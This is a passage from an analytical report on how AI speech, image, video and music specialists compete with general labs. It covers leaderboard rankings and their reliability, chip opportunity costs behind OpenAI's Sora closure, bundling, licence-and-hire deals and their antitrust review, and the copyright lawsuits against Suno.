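| 28 September | Alibaba Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS | General lab | Controlled voices | 1177 | Not given |
| 28 September | ElevenLabs Eleven v4 | Specialist | Artificial Analysis, board not named in the main claim | Not given | Not given |

The two claims of 28 September can both be true if ElevenLabs meant the provider leaderboard, or if v4 overtook Alibaba's model that day. ElevenLabs was already near the top. Artificial Analysis' *v3 Conversational Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis* gives the older v3 Conversational model an Elo of about 1220 on provider voices.

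Google's claim is based on different leaderboards. Voice Arena also uses human votes, but the comparison Google published left out Alibaba, Inworld and Speechify. In English, Google's cheaper model came first and its flagship was seven points behind Cartesia's Sonic 3.6. Google's advantage was much larger in some other languages. In Japanese, its flagship was 184 points ahead of Eleven v3, which means listeners would be expected to prefer Google's model 74% of the time. An English ranking can therefore be a poor guide for a company that dubs films into Japanese.

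Cartesia led none of these rankings but was never far behind. In June it was fourth, 16 points below Alibaba, and in September it was 19 points below Google's best English result.

ElevenLabs still claimed first place for Eleven v4 when it updated its announcement on 19 October. By early December that claim was nearly seven weeks old, and Inworld's lead in May had lasted four weeks at most. Eleven v4 may well have lost first place since that update, especially if its lead was as narrow as the earlier ones.

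A model that loses first place can still be close to the leader in quality, though. By summer, Inworld's TTS-1.5 Max had slipped to seventh, but it was only 33 points behind first place, so listeners would have chosen it over the leader 45% of the time.

The general labs' improvement matters more than the order at the top. The December 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS scored 1037 on the summer board and ranked 59th. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, released four months later, scored 1212 and ranked third. A model Alibaba released in September 2025 scored 933, and one from July 2026 scored 1227, a gap at which listeners would prefer the newer model 84% of the time. So a speech specialist's lead can disappear within a year once a general lab makes a serious effort. OpenAI apparently had not made one by then, since its highest-ranked model on the board dated from November 2023 and was 26th.

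### Images and video

In image generation, the lead has moved from specialists to general labs. Midjourney v6 was ahead when Artificial Analysis opened its image leaderboard in 2024, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. Black Forest Labs, another specialist, took first place at the start of October 2024 with FLUX1.1 [pro], and Recraft, also a specialist, replaced it later that month. OpenAI took the lead in spring 2025, and two other general labs, ByteDance and Google, held it later that year.

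This fits the technical evidence that specialisation helps less in images than in speech, but image specialists still compete. In 2026 the independent developer Reve reached second place on Design Arena, another voting site, with Reve 2.0. It was 34 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, which means voters would be expected to prefer Reve 2.0 in 55% of comparisons between the two.

Video has been more evenly contested. Runway announced in December 2025 that Gen-4.5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video board, ahead of models from Google and OpenAI. Less than a year later, in Black Forest Labs' tests, FLUX 3 was preferred over Gen-4.5 77% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 210 Elo points. It was preferred over Google's Gemini Omni Flash 52% of the time, equivalent to a lead of only 14 points. These tests deserve the same caution as ElevenLabs'. They suggest that a video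 model can fall from first place to well behind within a year, and that in late 2026 at least one specialist was about level with a Google model.

### How far to trust the votes

The choice of prompts affects which model wins. In Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark*, vetted native speakers listen to two clips and pick the one that "sounds more human". Its 500 prompts keep the hesitations and false starts of ordinary speech, and they are private so that developers can't tune their models to them. The benchmark also includes recordings of real people for comparison. But it leaves out dramatic acting, so it would miss much of what ElevenLabs says is new in v4. Design Arena also warns that the voice can matter as much as the model.

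Inworld's TTS-2 shows how much leaderboards can disagree. It ranked first on provider voices in early May. In mid-June, Vapi, which sells tools for building voice agents, ranked it eighth on its own index (*Inworld TTS-2*, 2026). The difference may be due partly to Vapi's test, which included cloned voices at telephone quality, and partly to chance, because TTS-2 had only 30 votes and Vapi gave its likely rank as anywhere from fourth to 18th. In Google's table of results on Hume's index, TTS-2 came last of eight models with 0.576, while OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts, which did badly on Voice Arena, scored 0.740.

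Quick votes can favour showy speech as well as showy pictures. For example, voters may prefer a lively voice that would be tiring over a ten-hour audiobook. Voters who are native English speakers from the US and UK may also judge an Indian or Nigerian accent differently from the customers who would hear it.

A company can improve its leaderboard position without improving its model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private versions on Chatbot Arena, the best-known voting site for chatbots, and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but picking the best of several scores tends to inflate the result. If a company enters ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of 16 points, the highest score will overstate the model's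 quality by about 13 points on average, through luck alone. That is half the gap between first and fifth place on the summer speech leaderboard. The evaluator could remove this error by collecting new votes after release and discarding the old ones.

Singh and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data. In their experiment, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on similar prompts. A voting site can therefore favour large developers in two ways, because they can afford more versions of a model and they learn more from the votes.

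Chatbot Arena's faults don't necessarily apply to speech leaderboards. Artificial Analysis doesn't carry old votes over to an updated model, and it limits how much any one opponent can influence a rating. But it lets developers request particular voices for the provider leaderboard, which gives a company with a large voice library more chances to find one that wins.

Companies can also choose how to describe a result. On 28 May, Inworld (2026) advertised the "#1 realtime TTS" on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, which compared its model only with other realtime models. Six days later, Google's model was five points ahead of Inworld's in the overall ranking.

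Google's use of Hume's index raises a conflict of interest. *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Hume's founder, Alan Cowen, now works at Google and co-wrote the announcement of the new speech models. Google came first on a benchmark made by his former company, which also has a commercial relationship with Google. None of this shows that anyone adjusted the test. Google DeepMind also published results that Google lost, including the measure of human-like variation, where Eleven v3 scored 5.00 against 4.58 for Google's flagship. But Google's team may know better than its competitors what scores well on the index, so the result needs support from an evaluator with no ties to either company. Artificial Analysis says it accepts no payment from providers for listings or favourable results.

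### What the rankings miss

Rare failures barely affect scores based on pairwise votes. If a model with a 27-point lead garbled one clip in every 100 and lost all of those votes, its lead would fall only to about 23 points, but a bank would probably stop using a telephone agent that garbled one sentence in 100. Artificial Analysis therefore runs a separate pronunciation test, in which reviewers check whether a model reads items such as "6'2"" and "a.chen@ucsf.edu" correctly. It also runs its own measurements of time to first audio, including any silence at the start of a clip, which gives buyers a fairer comparison than the sellers' own figures.

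A single overall score can also hide differences in how well models follow directions. On Hume's test of following one style instruction, Inworld's TTS-2 scored 4.15, compared with 3.89 for Eleven v3 and 3.37 for Cartesia's Sonic 3.6. The order was reversed on the overall index, with Cartesia far ahead and Inworld last. An audiobook producer who directs every line might still reasonably choose Inworld.

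None of these speech boards tests whether a voice agent understood the caller or gave a good answer. Scale Labs runs a board for spoken conversation, where models lost votes in the early turns mostly because they misunderstood what they heard. After about ten turns, the content of their answers became the bigger problem. A specialist that supplies only the voice has little influence over either problem.

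Price can outweigh a small difference in quality. On the summer board, Simba 3.2 cost $10 per million characters, and Eleven v3, which ranked tenth, cost $100. Kokoro, a small model with open weights, cost about 65 cents. Listeners would prefer Simba to Kokoro 73% of the time, but the developer of an app that reads out millions of weather reports might not pay 15 times as much for the preferred voice. But ElevenLabs' revenue suggests that many of its customers were paying for something other than a high rank or a low price.

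## How general labs decide to build, bundle, buy or leave

OpenAI's highest-ranked speech model in summer 2026 was still the one from 2023. OpenAI has the researchers to improve on it, so it probably fell behind Google because the two companies used their chips differently. Every leading lab was short of chips in 2026, and chips used for voices or video aren't available for a coding assistant or for training the next main model.

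### The value of a chip-hour

When chips are scarce, the real cost of using one is whatever else the lab could have done with it. Economists call this the opportunity cost. A product should keep its chips only if:

(R − C) / H + S ≥ V

R is the product's revenue, and C is its costs other than chips, such as moderation, storage and payment fees. C excludes chips because the lab pays for them whichever product runs on them. H is the number of chip-hours the product uses. S is its strategic value per chip-hour, meaning benefits that don't appear in its own revenue, such as new subscribers or research that helps another project. V is what the next best use of the chips would bring in per chip-hour, including any strategic value of its own.

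Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Per chip-hour (invented) | Video app | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.00 | $8.00 |
| Costs other than chips | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Margin before the cost of chips | $2.50 | $7.00 |

If a chip costs $2.00 an hour to own and run, the video app earns a profit of 50 cents per chip-hour. But if coding customers are waiting for capacity, the lab gives up $4.50 for every hour it leaves a chip with the app. Running 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours, so the lab gives up $32.4 million. The lab should close this profitable app unless its strategic value is at least $32.4 million a month.

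Once the shortage ends and the lab can serve all its coding customers, the best alternative to using a spare chip for the video app might be to rent it out for $2.40 an hour. The video app would then be a slightly more valuable use of the chip.

Even during a shortage, a specialist's cost is the market rent for chips, because it has no coding assistant that could use them instead. If the rent is $2.40 an hour, the same video app would make the specialist a profit of 10 cents an hour. Specialists can therefore make money from products that a general lab is right to close, though a severe shortage would also raise their rent.

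Companies don't publish these calculations, but two have described their priorities. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said Google plans first for the computing it needs to train leading models, then for core businesses such as Search, YouTube and Cloud. He added that Cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand.

In January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that Azure, the company's cloud business, would have grown by "over 40" per cent, rather than the reported 39 per cent, if it had received all the graphics processors that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had given priority to its own Copilot assistants and to research. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said the company didn't want to maximize just one business and considered the long-term value of customers across all of them.

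Speech should pass this test more easily than video, because a small model can produce a minute of speech with little computing power. OpenAI left video, the modality most at risk when chips run short.

### OpenAI leaves video

OpenAI previewed its first Sora video model in February 2024. On 30 September 2025, it introduced Sora 2, a more realistic model that also generated dialogue and sound effects, together with a Sora app (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). People could put themselves into short videos and let other users include their likeness too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, OpenAI hoped to build a social network around these videos and said the model might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", comparing it to the model behind the first ChatGPT.

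OpenAI's Sora app passed a million downloads within a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT had, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). New downloads then fell 32% from November to December, normally a good month for apps, according to Appfigures data cited in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios puts the fall at 45% by January. MacRumors attributes part of the decline to OpenAI's limits on celebrity likenesses, imposed after complaints about deepfakes.

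In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in OpenAI's Sora and to invest $1 billion in the company. According to The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*, the aim was to bring the technology into the Disney+ streaming service.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, less than six months after the app's launch. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the closing date for the app and website, and 24 September for the API, through which other companies' software used the model. Disney ended its partnership with OpenAI, saying it respected the decision "to exit the video generation business". A source told Axios that no money had changed hands. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy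 shares), with no cash licence fee. OpenAI therefore lost an expected investment and the right to use Disney's characters, but had no cash to return.

OpenAI attributed the closure to limited computing power. Its spokesperson told Engadget that the company was closing the app and API "as we focus and compute demand grows", and that the Sora researchers would keep working on world simulation to advance robotics. Finance chief Sarah Friar told CNBC, as quoted by The Decoder, "We just are facing a lack of compute." She also said the decision was "not a 'never.'"

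The Wall Street Journal reported that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, a figure that Kotaku says the newspaper attributed to one person familiar with the matter. The Journal also reported that daily users peaked at about a million and then fell below 500,000. The DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* relays reports that OpenAI had already moved Sora's chips to a new model, code-named Spud, which ran coding and business products. It adds that the Sora team had proposed another video model for use inside ChatGPT, but the company rejected it because of the cost of training.

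If the reported loss is right, it came to $365 million a year, or about $2 a day for each remaining user. That was less than 2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, so OpenAI could have afforded it for a product it considered important. The reported transfer of chips to Spud suggests that the loss mattered less than what OpenAI could earn by using the chips elsewhere.

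The Decoder argues that weak demand was probably the deciding factor, since OpenAI wouldn't have closed a fast-growing app. This is compatible with Friar's account. An app that loses half its users has less revenue and strategic value per chip-hour, so it is an obvious candidate for closure when another product needs the chips. A later article in The Decoder reportedly also describes concern inside OpenAI that low-quality videos might damage the company's brand, which would lower S even more.

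Closing Sora saved OpenAI the cost of training better video models as well as the cost of serving users. By the time of the closure, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video leaderboard, behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. To catch up, OpenAI would have had to pay for another round of training, and then another when competitors pulled ahead again.

OpenAI may still get something from Sora, its old video model. Bill Peebles, Sora's former head, has founded a video company with the film executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that the company planned to train its own models and sell to filmmakers. In October 2026, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活*, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI was in talks to let the start-up adapt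 Sora and sell software or services based on it, in return for shares. They had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights.

Such a deal would make sense under the chip-hour rule if the start-up paid for its own computing. OpenAI would keep a stake in video without taking chips from ChatGPT. Its exit would also have created a new specialist, led by someone who knows how the abandoned model works.

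### Why Google stayed, and what a bundle does to prices

Google was also short of chips, but it kept making video models, as did xAI. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said Google's supply was still tight in July. Google had launched its Omni video model in May, and Pichai reported a 40% increase in the number of people making videos in the Gemini app each day.

One likely reason is that video has more strategic value for Google. It owns YouTube, sells advertising and rents computing to businesses, so it can use one video model in several places. OpenAI had a new app with falling downloads and a plan to add video to ChatGPT. Google could also pay for a long effort out of existing profits. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, had operating income of $40.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

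Google's Gemini app can make songs, images and video. The company offers a free tier and paid AI plans. According to the first-quarter call, those plans contributed noticeably to growth in Google One subscriptions. In the *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai pointed to existing business customers of Google's cloud who buy its models for images (Imagen), video (Veo), speech (Chirp) and music (Lyria).

General labs are not consistently cheaper than specialists when both charge by usage. The table gives list prices from late 2025 for general labs and for image and video specialists, and from summer 2026 for speech specialists.

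| Modality | Model | Type of company | List price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, per million characters | Inworld TTS-1.5 Mini | Specialist | About $5 |
| | Speechify Simba 3.2 | Specialist | $10 |
| | OpenAI tts-1 | General lab | $15 |
| | Google Chirp 3 HD | General lab | $30 |
| | ElevenLabs Eleven v3 | Specialist | $100 |
| Images, each | Google Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | General lab | 3.9 cents |
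| | Black Forest Labs FLUX.1 Kontext [pro] | Specialist | 4 cents |
| Video, per second | Runway Gen-4 Turbo | Specialist | 5 cents |
| | OpenAI Sora 2 | General lab | 10 cents |
| | Google Veo 3.1 | General lab | 40 cents |

General labs' low costs or large budgets had not produced prices that specialists couldn't match. Google and Black Forest Labs charged almost exactly the same for an image, and the two cheapest speech models in the table came from specialists. Some of the products differ in more than price, though, since Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 include sound and Gen-4 Turbo makes silent video. Newer models have also replaced several of them.

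Bundling works differently, because the customer has already paid. Suppose a small business subscribes to an office package that includes an image generator, and an image specialist offers a better one for $30 a month. The business thinks the better pictures are worth an extra $12 a month to it. If each generator cost $30 on its own, the business would choose the specialist's. But the bundled one costs nothing extra, so the specialist's product has to be better by $30 worth, which is its entire price. It isn't, and the business stays with the worse generator. (These figures are invented too.)

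In general, a bundle beats a better standalone product when:

extra value of the better product < its full price − extra price of the bundled one

Heavy and professional users are the least likely to accept the bundled tool. A publisher may lose a contract if an audiobook sounds flat, so better audio could be worth far more to it than the price of a specialist subscription. Someone who wants a birthday picture twice a year has little reason to pay for anything beyond the bundle. If bundling is the main threat, specialists will probably lose casual users first and keep the customers who earn money from the output.

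A similar effect exists in business software, even without a fixed subscription. Large companies often commit to spending a certain amount with a cloud provider over several years. If a company is behind on its commitment, using the provider's own speech model costs it little in practice, while a separate contract with ElevenLabs is new spending. Purchases through a cloud provider's marketplace can often count towards the commitment, which gives specialists another reason to sell through the marketplaces of companies that compete with them.

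Bundling costs the general lab money, however. DeepLearning.AI reports that the Sora app gave users about five free ten-second videos a day. At the API's price of 10 cents a second, those videos would have cost a developer $5 a day, or $150 a month. OpenAI's cost was presumably lower than its list price, but these users paid it nothing. ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, could make a limited number of 15-second clips.

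Labs set limits like these to conserve computing capacity. The limits also leave room for specialists, because anyone who needs hundreds of clips soon reaches the limit and has to pay for more somewhere. Bundling therefore threatens specialists most where each use needs little computing, as in speech and increasingly in images, because a lab can offer generous allowances there even during a chip shortage.

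### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

A general lab that wants to improve in a modality can also get the expertise from a specialist. In a licence-and-hire deal, it licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff but doesn't buy the company. Google DeepMind's agreement with Hume in January 2026 shows how this works:

1. Google took a licence. Because it was non-exclusive, Hume could go on using the technology and license it to others.
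2. Alan Cowen, Hume's chief executive, and the engineers who left with him became Google employees, so Google didn't need to buy their old company to get their knowledge.
3. Any licence fee in a deal of this kind goes to the start-up, whose board decides how much to keep and how much to pay out to shareholders. Google and Hume did not publish a price.
4. Hume appointed Andrew Ettinger, an investor and executive, to replace Cowen. It kept its name, its customers and the rest of its staff.

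Hume was not a failing company. eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) reports that Hume had raised $74 million and had BMW, Toyota and SoftBank among its customers. John Beadle, whose firm AEGIS Ventures had invested in Hume, expected revenue of $100 million in 2026, according to PYMNTS. Beadle had an interest in sounding optimistic, since customers might have wondered whether Hume would survive. Hume later turned towards data and evaluation tools, which suggests that its original business became harder to continue without the people who had left.

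Google used the same method four months later with Contextual AI, which built systems that answer questions from a company's own documents. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay roughly $100 million and hire more than 20 researchers, including the chief executive, Douwe Kiela. Contextual did not specialize in a single modality, so Google evidently uses these deals to gain expertise generally, not only to catch up in speech.

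If the whole $100 million were a price for the researchers, it would be just under $5 million each, which is expensive for a start-up but cheap for Google. In April, Alphabet expected to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, so $100 million was less than five hours of that spending. The money could be well spent even if it led to only one improvement that prevented a failed training run, because a failed run also uses up chips that Google can't easily replace.

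In 2025 Meta bought some specialists and licensed technology from another. In July it bought PlayAI, a start-up that made synthetic voices, and in August it bought WaveForms, which worked on emotion in speech and was less than a year old. Later that month it licensed Midjourney's image and video technology for its own models and products. Midjourney stayed independent, and its founder and staff didn't move to Meta.

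| Deal | What the larger company got | What remained independent |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and PlayAI, July 2025 | The company | Nothing |
| Meta and WaveForms, August 2025 | The company | Nothing |
| Meta and Midjourney, August 2025 | A technology licence | Midjourney, with its leadership and subscription business |
| Google and Hume, January 2026 | A licence and about eight people, including the chief executive | Hume, under a new chief executive and soon in a different line of business |
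| Google and Contextual AI, May 2026 | A licence and more than 20 researchers, including the chief executive | Contextual AI, without those people |

A specialist's bargaining position probably explains some of these differences. Midjourney had a profitable subscription business and no venture investors waiting for a return, so it could sell a licence and refuse anything more. The founders of a young company with a strong team but few customers have less reason to continue, and may prefer jobs at a lab with far more computing power.

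A licence-and-hire deal can be worse than a sale for the people who stay behind. Every shareholder receives part of the price in an ordinary sale, but after a licence-and-hire deal staff may hold shares in a company that has lost its leaders, and how much they receive depends on the terms. In July 2025, Google hired the chief executive and key researchers of the coding start-up Windsurf in a $2.4 billion deal, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the remaining business within days. Inflection's founders and most of its staff went to Microsoft in 2024 in a deal worth $650 million. Inflection then stopped competing with consumer chatbots and turned to business customers.

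Meta's deals and Google's deal with Hume support the specialists' technical case, because computing power alone had not given either company the expertise it wanted. But the deals are less reassuring for a specialist's investors, because a general lab may be able to get most of what it wants by hiring eight employees.

### How competition authorities treat these deals

eWeek says that such structures let large technology companies acquire talent without the oversight that usually comes with a purchase. This is only partly true. They can avoid automatic review before a deal closes, but authorities may still investigate.

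In the United States, companies must notify the government and wait before completing a purchase of shares or assets above a threshold, which was $133.9 million in 2026. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't, and neither does hiring someone. The buyer therefore has a good reason to choose a non-exclusive licence even if it wants to keep the technology from competitors. The deal's structure may have made no difference for Contextual AI, since a purchase at about $100 million would have been below the threshold anyway, but it mattered more for deals the size of Inflection or Windsurf.

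The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition authorities, can challenge a deal that harms competition even if the companies did not have to report it. In 2024 it opened inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and a similar one between Amazon and Adept. In January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid review.

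European authorities have gone further in defining what counts as a merger. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had in effect acquired part of Inflection's business, because Inflection's team brought its know-how to Microsoft, which also had a licence to the technology. The authority could therefore review the deal under merger law. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor and its departure made little difference to customers.

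The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small for the Commission to review it directly. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review the deal, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the genetics companies Illumina and Grail, that countries can't refer mergers they have no power to review themselves. Germany's competition authority similarly regarded the deal as a merger, but found that it had no jurisdiction because Inflection had done too little business in Germany.

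The British reasoning could easily apply to Hume, where Google also hired a team and took a licence. Showing harm would be harder because many companies sell speech models, several rank close to Google's, and Hume still exists. An authority looking at this deal by itself would probably find enough competition left.

But sales figures may be a poor guide to competition in a field with few experts. If everyone Google hired from Hume was among the 50 to 100 great audio researchers Staniszewski estimates there are, one small deal moved 8% to 16% of them to a single company. The true share is probably lower, but a few more deals of that size could make it hard for a new speech specialist to find the people it needs, even if each deal looked harmless to the authority that examined it.

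## Training data and copyright as a competitive cost

Copyright owners have sued both specialists and general labs for training on their work. Anthropic, a general lab, agreed in September 2025 to pay the largest known sum, $1.5 billion, to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books. Music publishers have since sued it for up to $150,000 a song, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could pay the authors and stay in business because it makes its money from its Claude models, which write, program and answer questions.

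A specialist has fewer options in a copyright dispute than a general lab. Its training data may come mostly from one industry, and in music three companies (Universal, Sony and Warner) control most of the valuable recordings. Copyright owners can also ask a court to stop a developer from using their works. A general lab might then have to switch off one feature, while a company that only generates music could lose its entire product. A lab with valuable shares can offer them instead of cash, as OpenAI did in its abandoned deal for Disney's characters. A start-up can offer shares too, but a record company may not want them if its own lawsuit could bankrupt the start-up.

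### Suno and the record companies

The three major record companies sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York in June 2024. Akin's *Copyright Allegations Levied Against Music Generators* (2024) describes how the companies had written prompts that listed the features of well-known recordings. One prompt asked for a smooth Canadian male singer, jazz pop from 2004 and "buble". The companies offered the resulting songs as evidence that the originals were in the training data.

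In its first answer to the court, Suno said it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) quotes an early investor as saying they probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had started with label deals, because the company needed to build its product "without the constraints". A competitor that waited for permission would have started later and with less music.

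Suno settled with Warner in November 2025. The companies kept the terms private, but Suno agreed to license Warner's music and to replace its existing models with licensed ones during 2026.

The amended complaint against Suno, filed on 25 August 2026, still lists Sony and two Universal companies as plaintiffs, so Universal had not settled with Suno by then. Some reports said that Universal and Sony had settled too, possibly because Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. AI Law Wiki's *News Major Labels Settle Suno Udio 2026* (2026) made this mistake and corrected it.

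Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion despite the remaining lawsuits, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). The article names only Warner as having settled with the company.

The labels' original complaint against Suno covered 560 recordings, which they had picked as examples. After they gained access to Suno's training data through the court process, they searched it with Audible Magic, a service that identifies recordings by their acoustic fingerprints. In May they asked to add 61,026 recordings, which they called "only a small fraction" of the matches, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. Judge Dennis Saylor refused in August but suggested a separate case. Universal and Sony filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according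 to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

The number of recordings matters because US law lets copyright owners claim damages for each registered work without proving their losses. The table shows what the total would be in the second case for different amounts per recording.

| Basis for the award | Per recording | Total for 60,202 recordings |
|---|---|---|
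| Minimum if the infringement was innocent | $200 | $12 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $45 million |
| Roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay per book | $3,000 | $181 million |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $1.8 billion |
| Maximum if the infringement was wilful | $150,000 | $9 billion |

Damages for the original 560 recordings would total $84 million at the highest rate, which Suno could have paid from its June funding round. In the second case, an average of about $6,600 per recording would use up the whole $400 million. Suno could survive a settlement like Anthropic's, but probably not an award near the ordinary maximum.

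The labels also accuse Suno of "stream ripping", which means saving audio from a service that only offers it for streaming. Suno admits it obtained audio from YouTube with the program YT-DLP, but denies that this was unlawful. The labels argue that Suno bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", a technical barrier to downloading. Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) puts the extra damages at up to $2,500 per violation, or about $150 million if the court counted one violation per recording.

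This claim could succeed even if the training was legal. Suno's lawyers called the claim an attempt to get around fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. They argue that the law forbids breaking a barrier to access, whereas YouTube's cipher only prevents copying of audio that anyone can hear. In April, a New York judge refused to dismiss a similar claim against Udio, and in August Saylor let the labels add theirs against Suno. Neither decision settles whether Suno's argument is right.

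Settling with the major labels wouldn't end Suno's legal trouble, because a song usually has two copyrights, one in the recording and another in the words and music. Round Hill Music, a publisher, sued in August and said its damages could approach or exceed $1 billion. Owners of rights to music by Elvis Presley and Eminem also sued in November (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*).

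### The dispute over v6

Suno launched v6, the licensed models it had promised, on 9 September 2026 and retired its older models the same day. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, said that Suno had trained v6 from scratch on its partners' music and user data, and had used nothing from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026).

Universal and Sony claim in their September complaint that Suno's v6 nonetheless infringes their copyrights. They allege that Suno used knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to reproduce the behaviour of an old one (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*).

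In ordinary training, a music model receives part of a real recording and learns to predict the next fraction of a second. In distillation, it learns to match an older model's output, which can be a song that model generated or the probability it gave to each possible next sound. The labels call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree" because a new model trained this way can pick up much of what the old one learned from their recordings, even if its developer never uses those recordings again.

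Suno denies the accusation and says the user data consists of preferences. Its service makes two versions of each song, and Suno learns from which one the user prefers, much as an image company can learn from its users' choices. That would teach v6 what people like without necessarily training it to imitate the older models' songs.

Other evidence supports the labels' technical description, which is roughly correct if Suno trained v6 directly on songs its users generated. Suno's terms of service allow it to train on those songs. Begeek lists users' creations among the material that Suno says it used, and Schwarzkopp reports that chief executive Mikey Shulman described v6 as building partly on the outputs of earlier versions.

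Training v6 on Suno's own songs might still be legal. American copyright in a recording protects only the recorded sounds themselves, so another band can make a recording that sounds almost the same, although it may need the songwriter's permission. In the original case, Suno points out that the labels do not appear to claim that its songs infringe their recordings. If those songs are lawful, training v6 on them may not count as copying the labels' recordings again. The labels answer that the songs owe their value to the original, unlicensed copying.

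How Suno trained v6 also affects what its competitors can do. Brody said that much of what makes these models better is "actually not the data". If he is right, a new company could build a good music generator with licences from only some of the major labels. But if v6 is good because it inherited what older models learned from unlicensed music, a company that licenses all its training music from the start has no such models to build on.

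### Why fair use may be harder for a specialist

American courts weigh four factors to decide whether copying was fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a different purpose from the original. Suno argues that its copying is "quintessential fair use" because it copied recordings only in a technical process that the public never sees, to make a new product. The labels reply that Suno copied music commercially to make competing music.

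Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes a growing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. This helps general labs, but it is less clear that it helps Suno, because a model trained on songs to make songs has a purpose much closer to that of the originals.

Contreras (2026), in a summary dated 30 July 2026, lists three American rulings on fair use in AI training:

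| Case | What the developer made | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | A legal search tool that competed with Thomson Reuters' own | Not fair use; under appeal |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | A general language model | Training was fair use; keeping a library of pirated books was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta | A general language model | Fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of harm |

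Ross, the specialist, was the only developer that lost on the training itself. It closed in 2021, before the ruling, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. However, its tool found existing legal text and did not generate anything new, so Suno and Midjourney can argue that their own use is more transformative.

The Kadrey ruling could hurt an AI music company even though Meta won. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that a flood of AI works could harm the market for human ones, even if no single AI work copied anything. He expected training to be illegal "in most cases" where authors could prove such "market dilution" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). Judge William Alsup rejected that theory in the Anthropic case.

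Universal and Sony are trying to provide the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. Their September complaint cites a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. But songs that nobody plays take little money from human musicians, however many are uploaded. National Law Review's *Universal Music Group May Have Admitted "Dilution" Theory in Copyright Infringement Case* (2026) argues that remarks by a Universal executive in March undermined the dilution theory.

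On 30 October, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. He has given both sides until 22 June 2027 to file their main motions in the first case, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), published in March, a music publishers' case against Anthropic was the only one that could reasonably be expected to produce a ruling that year. A decision in that case would concern a general model, so it might not help a specialist.

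A Munich court ruled against Suno in July 2026 in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. The decision has little bearing on the American cases because German law has no general fair-use defence, but it means that a win in Massachusetts would not be enough for a company that sells its service worldwide.

### Midjourney and the film studios

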